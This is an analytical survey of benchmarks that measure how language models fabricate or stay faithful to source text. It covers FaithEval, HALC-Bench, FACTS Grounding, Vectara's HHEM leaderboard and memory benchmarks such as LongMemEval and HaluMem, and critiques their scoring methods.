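Newer models still have trouble with changed facts. Gemma 4 31B answered 85.5% of one set of questions correctly from the original passages, but only 42.1% when the passages were changed to support a false answer. The highest score on the changed passages was 54.2%, by Qwen3.6-27B with thinking. GPT-4o, which is about two years older than these models, scored 47.5% on FaithEval's version of the task.

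### Telling a model not to make things up

The usual remedy for fabrication is an instruction in the prompt. *Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026) measured how such an instruction affects both fabrication and correct answers.

Their source is Honoré de Balzac's *La Comédie Humaine*, a cycle of novels and stories of about two million tokens, which they summarized to fit different prompt lengths. They inserted invented facts about the characters so that a model couldn't answer from memory. Each quiz had 30 questions testing whether the model could find a stated fact, draw an inference, and recognize that something was missing.

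In the first experiment, the researchers put all the facts in one paragraph and moved it through the text in ten steps at each of ten prompt lengths. In the second, they used the longest prompt each model accepts and distributed ten facts through it in nine patterns, some evenly spaced and others clustered at the start, middle or end.

Under the standard prompt, the model had to give the most logical answer that the text clearly supports. The stricter prompt also required it to reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the information was absent, and ended "Don't make it up." The table gives averages from the first experiment, with the standard prompt before the arrow and the stricter one after it. The fabrication rate is 100% minus the paper's faithfulness score.

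| Model | Facts found | Inferences correct | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4% → 98.0% | 98.5% → 98.9% | 13.5% → 13.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.4% → 90.3% | 95.8% → 92.1% | 25.9% → 10.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% → 78.8% | 58.5% → 58.0% | 16.8% → 17.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99.4% → 98.7% | 93.6% → 94.0% | 13.3% → 8.8% |

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call the loss of correct answers a "safety tax". In these results, only GPT-5 mini lost many. Its fabrication rate fell by more than half, but the share of facts it found fell by six percentage points overall, and from 89% to 72% at its maximum length. DeepSeek fabricated less and lost almost no correct answers, and the instruction had almost no effect on Gemini or Claude.

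The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the words "Don't make it up", because only the stricter prompt includes permission to abstain and a sentence for doing so. That permission alone might have produced most of the change.

The paragraph's position affected the scores of the same two models that did worse on long texts. When the paragraph was halfway through the text, GPT-5 mini's score for finding facts fell to about 80% and Claude's score for inferences fell to nearly 50%. Gemini and DeepSeek found facts almost equally well at every position.

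The paper also reports a "distributional collapse" when facts are scattered, but its figures complicate that account. With the standard prompt, GPT-5 mini found all ten facts when most of them were near the two ends of the text, and none in one of the patterns that bunched them in the middle. The paper treats this difference as statistically decisive, but the model answered all 30 questions of a quiz in one reply, so the ten failures may come from one bad reply rather than ten separate errors.

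FaithEval includes a smaller check of the same kind, which adds the "conflict" instruction to ordinary passages with no conflict in them. With the instruction added, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%.

### Why constant abstention gets a perfect score

In that failed quiz, GPT-5 mini found no facts and drew no correct inferences, but scored 100% on faithfulness. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili point out that any model that refuses every question would also score 100%, because their faithfulness score counts only questions whose answers are absent. They call this "faithfulness masking".

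A small example shows how much the choice of questions matters. Model A replies "Not mentioned" to everything, while model B reads well but makes some mistakes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 absent-fact questions | 100 correct | 90 correct |
| 100 answerable questions | 0 correct | 95 correct |
| All 200 questions | 50% | 92.5% |

On absent-fact questions alone, B, the useless model, scores ten points higher than A. Including answerable questions reveals B's weakness, but a single combined score still depends on the proportion of each type. With 180 absent-fact questions and 20 answerable ones, and the same success rates, A would score 90% and B 90.5%. A benchmark should therefore publish a separate score for each type of question.

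Answerable and absent-fact questions should also look alike. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on answerable questions from a dataset where one fact is enough and absent-fact questions from datasets that require several. The model then abstained on 95.6% of the several-fact questions even when the passage answered them, and it answered 83.2% of the one-fact questions when the fact was missing. It had apparently learned to recognise the type of question instead of checking the passage, and a model could pass a test with the same mismatch in the same way.

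When the team trained the same model on both versions of each question, its fabrication rate on several-fact questions fell from 56.6% to 18.1%, while wrong abstentions rose only from 6.5% to 10.6%. Reducing fabrication tends to lose some correct answers, but how many depends heavily on how developers train the model.

### HALC-Bench and recent commercial models

*HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, 2026) reports scores for several commercial models from 2026. Its 204 questions are about transcripts of company earnings calls published after the models' training ended. AIMultiple, which published the benchmark, is a technology research site that also offers to automate business processes with AI agents.

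Each question presents a claim about a metric that the call transcript never discusses, so the only correct reply is "not mentioned". One claim gives DocuSign's carbon emissions for a quarter as 8,700 metric tons. The authors searched each transcript for three to eight related terms to confirm that the metric was missing, then reviewed the remaining claims by hand. They placed the transcript near the beginning, middle or end of a long prompt, among documents that often discuss similar metrics for other companies.

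| Model | Prompt length (tokens) | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,000,000 | 98.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,000,000 | 96.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 200,000 | 94.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 150,000 | 94.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1,000,000 | 92.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 200,000 | 87.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 850,000 | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,000,000 | 73.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 250,000 | 33.3% |

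Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it searched the documents as a file with the tools in Anthropic's Claude Code, while the other models had the text in their prompts. Prompt lengths also varied almost sevenfold, so MiniMax's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 may be partly due to its much shorter prompt.

The larger weakness is that HALC-Bench has no answerable questions, so Model A from the example above would get 100%. A high score could reflect careful reading or a strong tendency to choose "not mentioned".

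A low score is also ambiguous, because the models label claims and don't write their own answers. "No" is a natural reply to a claim that the transcript doesn't support, but Dilmegani treats it as the most telling error, on the grounds that the model must have imagined a different figure in the transcript. How natural the reply is depends on the wording of the prompt, which the published method doesn't include.

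The item count also has a smaller discrepancy, since about 17 questions for each of 14 transcripts would make about 238, not 204. The results are reasonable evidence that GPT-5.4 Mini is weak at this task, especially as it also fabricated far more often than GPT-5.4 in the June RIKER tests. They don't show how often any of these models would invent an emissions figure if someone asked for one.

### Should a model follow a false passage?

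FaithEval's counterfactual task gives credit for answering that wood floats because it is magnetic when the passage says so. Ming and colleagues argue that fidelity to the source matters for personalized applications and for fields such as healthcare, finance and law. A company's own records often differ from public information, and the person asking usually wants to know what the records contain. A model's training data also goes out of date, and the model cannot reliably distinguish an error in a passage from a gap in its own knowledge.

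In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 clinical questions with reports of the relevant trials and replaced the real treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a toxic substance. A report might then describe the benefits of a bowling ball or mustard gas. Nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to judge whether the treatment led to a higher, lower or similar outcome, or answer "uncertain".

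The models often chose "uncertain" for the absurd treatments when they had no trial reports, but with the reports they answered much as they had for the real treatments. A prompt that encouraged scepticism helped only a little. With it, every model's average share of "uncertain" answers was less than 13 percentage points higher for the replaced treatments than for the originals. In one case, a model explained away a SIM card as perhaps a flat, absorbable material.

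Mo and colleagues accept that models should generally follow the source. A new drug's name would be as unfamiliar to a model as their made-up words, so a model that rejected every unfamiliar name would be useless for reading new research. They object that the models followed the source whatever it said, even when it involved poison, where a doctor would question the evidence.

The two benchmarks can therefore grade the same tendency in opposite ways. A model that follows its training when the text contradicts it loses marks on the passage about magnetic wood but behaves more safely on the one about mustard gas.

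Much of the conflict disappears if the model can write more than a label. It could write, "The passage attributes floating to magnetism, but this is wrong: wood floats because it is less dense than water." This reports the passage accurately and warns the reader. The warning isn't fabrication, because the model doesn't present it as coming from the passage. FaithEval can't reward the warning, since its prompt asks for only the exact answer. A grader that checks every claim in a longer reply against the passage might penalize the warning.

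## Free-text answers graded by models

RIKER and FaithEval mostly ask for short replies, such as a rent, a name or the word "unknown", that a program can compare with a key. People also ask models to summarize a lease or explain what it says about repairs, and those answers have no single correct form. One summary may give the start and end dates and another may say that the lease lasts twelve months, and both are right. A program can search a summary for "$1,850", but it can't search for every false detail, because a model could invent any number of them. Benchmarks for long answers therefore rely on judge models or an entailment classifier.

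### One verdict or one for each claim

The grader can give the whole answer a single verdict, which is a pass only if the source supports everything in it. Or it can split the answer into claims and check each one. Suppose a model summarizes the lease from the first section like this:

"The lease runs for twelve months from 1 March 2026. The rent is $1,850 a month, due on the first. Tenants with a pet pay a $300 deposit."

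| Claim | Does the lease support it? |
|---|---|
| The lease starts on 1 March 2026 | Yes |
| It lasts twelve months | Yes, from the two dates |
| The rent is $1,850 a month | Yes |
| Rent is due on the first | Yes |
| Tenants with a pet pay a $300 deposit | No |

A whole-answer grader fails this summary because of the deposit. A claim-by-claim grader gives it four out of five, or 80%. If the grader splits the text into sentences, the score drops to two out of three, or 67%, because the first two sentences contain two claims each. A claim-level score depends on how the grader divides the text.

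The two methods can also rank models differently. If two models each write ten summaries of five claims, and each model invents five claims in total, both have a fabrication rate of 10% by claim. But if one model's invented claims are spread over five summaries and the other's are all in one, their rates by summary are 50% and 10%.

Whole-answer grading penalizes longer answers, even when each claim is equally reliable. If each claim has a 1% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, a summary with five claims fails about 5% of the time and one with twenty claims fails about 18% of the time. Claim-by-claim grading can instead reward longer answers, because a model can raise its score by adding claims that are easy to get right, such as who signed a lease.

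The whole-answer verdict seems more useful to someone who will act on a lease summary without reading the lease, because one invented deposit can be enough to harm them and they can't tell which claim is invented. An editor who plans to check every line would learn more from the share of bad claims. Both leaderboards below publish whole-answer scores.

### How FACTS Grounding scores an answer

Google's FACTS Grounding has 1,719 prompts, 860 of them public and 859 private. Outside contractors wrote requests about documents from the web, mainly in medicine, law, technology, finance and retail. One document describes a robot that cleans skyscraper windows, and the request is to explain how the robot works and what it means for current window cleaners. According to *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, documents are up to 32,000 tokens long but average 2,500, so the scores mostly reflect short texts.

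The contractors avoided requests that needed creative writing, mathematics or expert knowledge, and each request had to be answerable from the document. The benchmark therefore has no questions that deliberately ask about missing facts, so a high score doesn't show that a model would admit, for example, that a lease has no pet clause.

An answer has to pass two checks, one by a "quality judge" and one by a "grounding judge" (Google DeepMind, 2024). In the first version, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each did both checks.

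The quality check removes evasive answers. If a user asks for the main reasons that revenue fell in the third quarter, a model might reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". A grounding judge would accept that reply, but it gives no reasons. The benchmark disqualifies such an answer and counts it as a failure only if all three judges reject it. Google's researchers chose this rule to filter out the worst answers while keeping the score mainly a measure of grounding.

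Google also tried showing the quality judges the document, but their verdicts matched the correct labels better when they saw only the request and the answer. A judge without the document can detect a vague reply, but it can't detect that an answer gives only two of the five reasons listed in a report. For the image questions in the same suite, Google had people list the essential facts for each question, and answers that leave out too many of them fail. FACTS Grounding has no such list, so it measures fact recall only crudely.

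Disqualification lowered the launch scores by 0.4 to 2.9 points and swapped the top two models. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 85.8% to 82.9%, and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 85.6% to 83.6%.

In the grounding check, the judges assess each sentence separately, but one unsupported claim fails the whole answer. Google tested seven judge prompts on 402 labelled answers, and for each judge the prompt whose results best matched the labels was one that assessed sentences separately. Gemini and GPT-4o had to label each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradicted by the document, or not in need of support, as with a greeting. Their instructions were to be very strict and to use outside knowledge only if it was trivial.

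The labels "unsupported" and "contradicted" roughly correspond to fabrication and misreading. The leaderboard combines them into one failing verdict, so readers can't tell whether a model mostly invents facts or mostly misreads the ones it was given.

The final score is the average of the three judges' scores, not a majority vote. Each judge's score is the share of answers it accepts after disqualification, so an answer that two judges accept counts as two thirds of a pass. A model that scores 80% has a failure rate of 20%, but that rate includes misreadings and evasive answers as well as fabrications.

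### Judges from the companies under test

Google built the benchmark, supplied one of the three judge models and took the first three places at launch. *Google's DeepMind Aims to Fix LLMs' Lying Ways*, a report on the site Hackster, said critics might question this. All three judges were also on the leaderboard. Readers can check how much this mattered using the published scores from each judge, averaged here over the public and private prompts.

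| Tested model | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | GPT-4o as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 87.9% | 77.3% | 85.6% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 87.7% | 78.6% | 82.5% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.0% | 72.0% | 81.1% | 80.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7% | 69.8% | 83.9% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 72.8% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 69.0% | 51.2% | 64.8% | 61.7% |

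The judges favoured their own answers by 3.23% on average. Claude ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet second, while the other two judges ranked it fifth. GPT-4o ranked itself third, higher than either of the other judges ranked it.

However, the OpenAI and Anthropic judges also ranked a Gemini model first. Without the Gemini judge, the top two models keep their places, but Gemini 1.5 Pro drops from third place to just behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 76.6% to 76.8%. Google's lead at launch was therefore mostly genuine, as far as these judges can show.

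The judges differed in strictness much more than they favored their own answers. GPT-4o accepted 51% of o1-preview's answers, while Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 69% of the same answers. Averaging makes this harmless for a ranking in which the same panel grades every model, but the percentage depends heavily on which models are the judges.

### New judges in December 2025

Google kept the prompts for version 2 and changed the graders. *The FACTS Leaderboard* describes a panel of two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, with a slightly revised judge prompt. The team chose this combination after comparing several models and both prompts with human ratings of a separate set of 320 answers. Its December 2025 results, with a 95% interval of two to three points either side, include these:

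| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 61.8% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 36.2% |

FACTS Grounding is now one of four tests in a larger suite, whose overall average is easy to mistake for the grounding score. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average, 68.8%, but came fourth on grounding, where it trailed the older Gemini 2.5 Pro by more than the margin of error.

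By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led the grounding board with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that tracks AI leaderboards. This is two points above the December leader and 26 points above GPT-5.1. The gap between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 may partly reflect different settings, since the December table doesn't give GPT-5.1's reasoning effort. These scores are seven to ten months old and don't cover models released since.

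The two judges ranked second and third in December. Neither Anthropic nor xAI had a model on the panel, though Anthropic had one in version 1. With two judges instead of three, each judge's bias has more effect on the scores. If the new judges inflate their own scores about as much as the old ones did, GPT-5 gains roughly 1.6 points from being on the panel. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.5 is 7.5 points, so self-preference of that size wouldn't explain the lead. Models from the same company as a judge can still score low, as o3 and GPT-5.1 did.

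The change of judges did more damage to comparisons over time. The *FACTS Grounding* page on LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 85.3%, apparently from the version 1 judges. In version 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% and Flash 69.9%, about 14 and 15 points lower on the same prompts. The preview may have differed a little from the later model, but nearly all of the drop must come from stricter grading. Putting both sets of scores on one chart would make it look as if models had become much worse at using documents during 2025.

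Google's main safeguards are the version number and new scores for every model in the December table. Readers can't use them to convert old scores into new ones, because the launch and December tables have no models in common. Google could have solved this by having both panels grade the same saved answers and publishing the difference in scores.

### Vectara's leaderboard

The other widely used leaderboard, run by Vectara, uses an entailment classifier instead of judge models. Vectara sells software for retrieval-augmented generation and has tested models on summarization since 2023. It grades them with its own Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), which it also sells access to as a hallucination detector. None of the chatbot developers on the leaderboard controls the grader, which removes direct self-preference, but Vectara has a commercial interest in showing that models still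 hallucinate.

The test has three steps:

1. The model receives an article and an instruction to summarize it briefly from the text alone.
2. HHEM compares the summary with the article and gives it a score between 0 and 1.
3. Any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated, and the share of such summaries is the model's hallucination rate.

This rate is a share of summaries, and it includes misreadings as well as fabrications. The threshold also discards information, since scores of 0.02 and 0.49 both count as failures and scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both count as passes. If many of a model's summaries score near 0.5, a small change in the classifier can change the model's rate a lot.

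Vectara leaves refusals out of its hallucination rate and publishes a separate answer rate, the share of articles that the model summarized. Suppose a model hallucinates on half of the 50 hardest articles in a set of 1,000, and on 4% of the rest. Its hallucination rate is 6.3%. If it refuses to summarize those 50, its hallucination rate drops to 4% and its answer rate to 95%, which is the minimum for Vectara's list of the best 25 models. FACTS Grounding would count a refusal as a failure if all the judges agreed that it didn't meet the request.

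Vectara also has no equivalent of the quality check. "The manual describes how the device starts up" is an empty summary of a technical manual, but the manual supports it. Vectara publishes the average summary length, which would reveal a model that always wrote so little, but not summaries of normal length that leave out the important parts.

In the earlier edition, models summarized 1,000 short documents, mostly CNN and *Daily Mail* news stories, according to SourcePulse's *hallucination-leaderboard by vectara*. The best models eventually did so well that their scores were close. With 1,000 documents, a model at 1.5% and one at 2% differ by five summaries, and a few mistakes by the classifier can reverse their order. Short news stories are also easy to summarize, so the test no longer separated models that might differ on a contract or a technical manual.

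### Why the rates rose in the newer edition

Vectara replaced the test in late 2025. The new classifier version and the range of document lengths below come from DEV.co's *hallucination leaderboard*, a third-party summary of the project.

| | Earlier edition | Newer edition |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 1,000 | 7,731 |
| Subjects | Mainly general news | Ten fields, including law, medicine, finance and technology |
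| Length | Short | 50 to about 24,000 words |
| Difficulty | Mostly simple | About half simple and half complex |
| Classifier | HHEM-2.1 | HHEM-2.3 |

Hallucination rates were much higher than before. At launch, the lowest was 3.3%, for Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B all exceeded 10%. DEV.co dates the board's latest update to May 2026, so the launch figures describe the models of late 2025, not the current ranking.

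Vectara attributes the increase to a new, larger and harder set of articles. The size can't be the reason, since more articles make a rate more precise but not higher. Difficulty is a better explanation, because within the new edition the same models, graded by the same classifier, had consistently higher rates on complex articles and generally higher rates on longer ones.

Some of the rise with article length may come from grading each summary as a whole. The new prompt limits a summary to 20% of the article, which allows ten words for the shortest text and almost 5,000 for the longest. A longer summary has more places for a mistake, as in the example with twenty claims. The classifier's single score may not behave exactly like a check of every claim. Even so, Vectara's figures can't show whether models make more mistakes per claim on long articles or only write more about them.

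Vectara changed the classifier and the prompt at the same time as the articles. The new prompt includes the instruction "Do not infer", which forbids even valid inferences. Vectara would have to score the same summaries with both HHEM-2.1 and HHEM-2.3 to find out how much of the increase came from the new classifier.

The grader had changed before. Vectara introduced HHEM-2.0 in April 2024, and its *HHEM 2.1* announced the next version along with a new leaderboard. The company kept the HHEM-1.0 rankings on a separate page, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Hallucination Leaderboard*, a copy of the project's description from August 2025. When the articles changed, it also retested a large set of models from the old board. These sensible precautions make rankings within each edition usable, but a rate of 2% in one edition still can't be compared with 10% in the next.

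Vectara has a separate leaderboard based on FaithJudge, a method that gives a judge model examples of hallucinations labelled by people. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* explains that the company developed the method because existing detectors had limitations.

Vectara pointed out that several of the models above 10% were "thinking" models, but in the June RIKER report most models fabricated less with thinking. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Vectara's launch figures compare different models, and only a comparison of one model in both modes would isolate the effect of thinking. The tasks also differ. A RIKER question forces the model to deal with a missing fact, whereas a summary lets it choose what to mention. A low rate on Vectara's board is good evidence that a model can shorten a text without adding to it, but weak evidence about how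 it will answer when a tenant asks about a pet deposit that doesn't exist.

Gemini 3 Pro failed on 13.6% of Vectara's articles and 31% of the FACTS prompts. The FACTS figure covers more varied requests, comes from different graders and includes disqualified answers, so the two rates are not directly comparable. On both leaderboards, the newest Google model of late 2025 was not the best one at keeping to a document.

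### Public and private prompts

Both makers hide test material, in different amounts, so that developers can't train on it. The documents in FACTS Grounding come from the web and may well be in the models' training data. Google argues that this is acceptable because the requests are new, the test measures use of the document rather than knowledge, and every leading model has trained on large amounts of web text. The second reason is the strongest. Remembering a document could even lower a model's score, since a true detail from memory is marked wrong if the supplied text doesn't support it. The third is weaker because companies train on different collections of text.

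Kaggle, a data-science platform that Google owns, runs the evaluations and keeps the 859 private prompts. The main score averages the public and private halves, so about half of it comes from prompts that any developer can download and practise on. A much higher score on the public half could suggest such practice, but a gap can also occur without it. In the paper that introduced the test, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 77.5% on the public prompts and 70.9% on the private ones. The private prompts aren't completely secret, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to its developer's servers.

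Vectara keeps all its articles private. This protects them better, but outsiders can't read the summaries that failed and decide whether HHEM was right. They can download an open version of the classifier, HHEM-2.1-Open, though DEV.co warns that it may perform differently from HHEM-2.3, which produces the rankings. With FACTS Grounding, outsiders can at least run the 860 public prompts themselves, as long as Google and OpenAI still offer the two judge models.

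## Tests of systems that store and recall memories

The benchmarks described so far put the whole source, or at least the relevant passage, in the model's prompt. An assistant that talks to the same person for months can't always work this way, because the conversations become too long or too expensive to reread for every reply. A memory system instead extracts facts from each conversation and stores them as notes, updates the notes when the facts change, and retrieves a few of them when the user asks something. The model then answers from those notes, usually without seeing the original conversation.

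Suppose Maria tells her assistant in March that she works at Mercy Hospital and in June that she has started a new job at Hillside School. In September she asks where she works. An error at any step can produce a false answer.

| Step | What goes wrong | Answer in September |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | In June the assistant mentions Park Clinic as her new employer. Maria doesn't confirm it, but the system stores it as a fact. | Park Clinic |
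| Updating | The system notices the new job but discards it because it conflicts with the March note. | Mercy Hospital |
| Retrieval | The note about Hillside School is in storage, but the search finds only the old one. | Mercy Hospital |
| Answering | The model has the right note and adds a detail that no note contains. | Hillside School, as head nurse |

The source is the conversation during extraction and the retrieved notes during answering. The answer "Park Clinic" is therefore faithful to the notes, although the notes contain a fabrication. "Mercy Hospital" is out of date but not invented. It appears twice in the table, so a grader who sees only the answer can't tell whether the update or the search failed.

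### LongMemEval and the final answer

Most memory benchmarks grade only the final answer. In one of the best known, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LongMemEval*, wrote 500 questions about simulated chats between a user and an assistant. The team came from UCLA, UC San Diego and Tencent AI Lab. There are seven types of question:

- a fact the user mentioned in one session
- something the assistant said in one session
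- a preference that should shape the reply
- facts from several sessions
- a fact that has changed, such as Maria's employer
- dates and the order of events
- a question with a false premise, where the right reply is "I don't know"

The researchers hid the evidence among unrelated chats. The shorter version of the test has about 115,000 tokens of history per question, and the longer one has about 1.5 million tokens across 500 sessions.

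GPT-4o grades each reply yes or no, using instructions that vary by question type. Its grades agreed with those of human experts more than 97% of the time. When a fact has changed, a reply passes if it gives the new information, even if it also mentions the old. For example, "You left Mercy Hospital and now work at Hillside School" would pass.

Only 30 of the 500 questions test abstention. A system that never abstains could still score 94%, so the overall score is a poor measure of fabrication.

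Early results, though dated, show why scoring only the final answer isn't enough. In August 2024, Wu and colleagues tested two commercial assistants by hand on 97 questions with short histories. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered 58% correctly, and Coze, running the same model, answered 33%. GPT-4o got 92% when it could read the chats directly. ChatGPT usually recorded the facts but often altered them later as it compressed its notes, while most of Coze's errors came from never recording them. A developer would fix these problems in different places, but the scores alone don't distinguish them. The pilot had no abstention questions.

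*Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026) makes a similar objection to MemoryAgentBench, another test of final answers. Whether a low score labelled "selective forgetting" shows a missing ability depends on the questions and the scoring rule.

### How HaluMem builds its conversations

HaluMem (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in November 2025, checks the notes a system stores as well as its answers. The nine researchers work at China Telecom's research institute, Harbin Engineering University and MemTensor, a Shanghai company. Seven of them also co-wrote the paper that introduced MemOS, the memory system that got the best results.

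They built the dialogues in six stages:

1. Rules draft a virtual user with a fixed background, changeable circumstances such as job and health, and six to eight groups of preferences. GPT-4o checks and refines the draft.
2. A "life skeleton" sets out how the user's circumstances and preferences will change.
3. The plan becomes a series of dated events: an introduction, career events and everyday events.
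4. Each event gets a conversation summary and a list of *memory points*, the facts that a system should store. Each point has an importance weight and a record of any older fact it replaces.
5. The summaries become full conversations. Some contain distractors, which are false but plausible statements that the assistant makes and the user never confirms. An automatic check then compares the memory points with the finished text.
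6. The last stage produces questions, each with a reference answer and the memory points that support it.

One virtual user, Martin Mark, is a director at a healthcare consultancy who decides that his job is harming his health and looks for another.

Like RIKER, HaluMem starts with the facts and generates the text from them. *Ground Truth First* (2026) argues for this order because answer keys extracted from finished dialogues are often wrong. It cites an audit of LoCoMo, an older memory benchmark, that found damaging errors in 99 of 1,540 answers, or 6.4%. But HaluMem's dialogues don't come from fixed templates, so they aren't guaranteed to match the key as RIKER's text is. Eight people checked 700 sessions, about half of the smaller set, and judged 95.7% of the memory points and questions correct. The remaining 4.3% is not much lower than LoCoMo's error rate, although the two checks used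 different standards.

| | HaluMem-Medium | HaluMem-Long |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual users | 20 | 20 |
| Average history per user | About 160,000 tokens | About 1 million tokens |
| Average sessions per user | 69 | 121 |
| Rounds of dialogue | 30,073 | 53,516 |
| Memory points | 14,948 | 14,948 |
| Updates | 3,122 | 3,122 |
| Distractors | 2,648 | 2,648 |
| Questions | 3,467 | 3,467 |

The Long set adds irrelevant exchanges about mathematics and general knowledge to the Medium conversations. The facts and questions stay the same, so comparing the two sets shows how well a system handles irrelevant text.

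The 828 absent-fact questions, which Chen and colleagues call "memory boundary" questions, ask about details that the user never mentioned. Another 769 contain a false premise that the system should correct. The rest ask for a stated fact (746), a suggestion based on known preferences (746), a conclusion from several facts (198) or the latest version of a fact (180).

### How HaluMem scores each step

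The memory system receives the conversations one session at a time. After each session, its new notes are compared with the reference list, and the system answers any questions for that session.

| Task | Metric | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Recall | Reference memories stored correctly ÷ all reference memories |
| | Weighted recall | Sum of (importance × score) ÷ sum of importance |
| | Accuracy | Sum of the scores of all stored memories ÷ number of stored memories |
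| | Target precision | The same as accuracy, but only for stored memories that match the reference list |
| | False memory resistance | Distractors ignored ÷ all distractors |
| | F1 | 2 × recall × target precision ÷ (recall + target precision) |
| Updating | Correct, hallucination and omission rates | Correct, wrong or missed updates ÷ all required updates |
| Answering | Correct, hallucination and omission rates | Correct, wrong or missed answers ÷ all questions |

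GPT-4o is the judge throughout. For extraction, it gives each memory full marks, half marks or none. A stored memory counts as fully accurate only if everything in it follows from the conversation or the reference list. For an update, GPT-4o checks whether the new fact is correct, wrong or missing in the ten most relevant memories.

GPT-4o answers the questions using 20 retrieved notes, or up to 500 tokens of notes for a system called Memobase. It then judges each answer by comparing it with the reference answer and the facts that support that reference. An answer that both omits something and invents something counts as a hallucination.

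The answering hallucination rate also counts errors that aren't fabrications. "Mercy Hospital" would count as a hallucination because it contradicts the reference answer, although Maria did once work there. The prompts may also encourage guessing, because none has instructions for when the notes lack the answer and all limit the reply to about six words.

A system that stored nothing would have perfect false memory resistance, just as a model that always abstains never fabricates. F1 leaves out stored memories that match nothing on the reference list, so a system could invent any number of memories on other subjects without lowering its score.

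### What the six systems stored

Chen and colleagues tested MemOS, Zep, Supermemory, Memobase and two versions of Mem0, one of which also stores links between facts as a graph. Each cell gives the Medium result, then the Long one.

| System | Recall | Accuracy | False memory resistance | Correct updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% → 81.9% | 59.6% → 43.8% | 44.9% → 28.9% | 62.1% → 65.3% |
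| Mem0-Graph | 43.3% → 2.2% | 61.9% → 41.3% | 55.7% → 88.4% | 24.5% → 1.5% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% → 3.2% | 60.9% → 46.0% | 56.8% → 87.7% | 25.5% → 1.5% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% → 53.0% | 60.8% → 29.7% | 51.8% → 36.9% | 16.4% → 17.0% |
| Memobase | 14.6% → 6.2% | 32.3% → 25.6% | 80.8% → 85.4% | 5.2% → 4.1% |
| Zep | – | – | – | 47.3% → 37.4% |

Omission was the most common failure. On the Medium set, four of the five systems with an extraction score stored fewer than half of the reference memories. These gaps affected updating, because a system can't revise a fact it never stored. The systems missed between 37% and 94% of the updates, and hallucinated in at most 1.2% of them on either set.

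Chen and colleagues point out that this low hallucination rate doesn't mean updating is safe, because few facts reached the update stage. On the Medium set, Memobase made 5.2% of the required updates correctly and hallucinated 0.55%, so about one in ten of the updates it made was false.

MemOS led on recall and updates but had the lowest false memory resistance. It stored more than half of the assistant's false statements on the Medium set and about 71% on the Long set.

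The low accuracy scores are hard to interpret. Stored memories that matched the reference list usually received high marks, with target precision between 86% and 92% on the Medium set. Memories that didn't match the list received only about 4% to 15% of the available marks, calculated from the published totals. Either the systems invented most of what they stored outside the list, or the judge marked down true details because they weren't on it. Checking a sample of those memories against the conversations would show which explanation is right.

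The omission rate for updates may also overstate the harm. In the published example, in the old memory, Martin is considering a new career because of "health impacts", and the new one specifies his mental health. A system that kept the old version would miss a required detail but would hardly mislead anyone.

### How errors reached the answers

| System | Correct | Hallucinated | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
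| MemOS | 67.2% → 64.4% | 15.2% → 16.6% | 17.6% → 19.0% |
| Zep | 55.5% → 50.2% | 21.9% → 22.5% | 22.6% → 27.3% |
| Mem0-Graph | 54.7% → 32.4% | 19.3% → 21.8% | 26.1% → 45.7% |
| Supermemory | 54.1% → 53.8% | 22.2% → 22.2% | 23.7% → 24.0% |
| Mem0 | 53.0% → 28.1% | 19.2% → 17.3% | 27.8% → 54.6% |
| Memobase | 35.3% → 33.6% | 30.0% → 29.5% | 34.7% → 37.0% |

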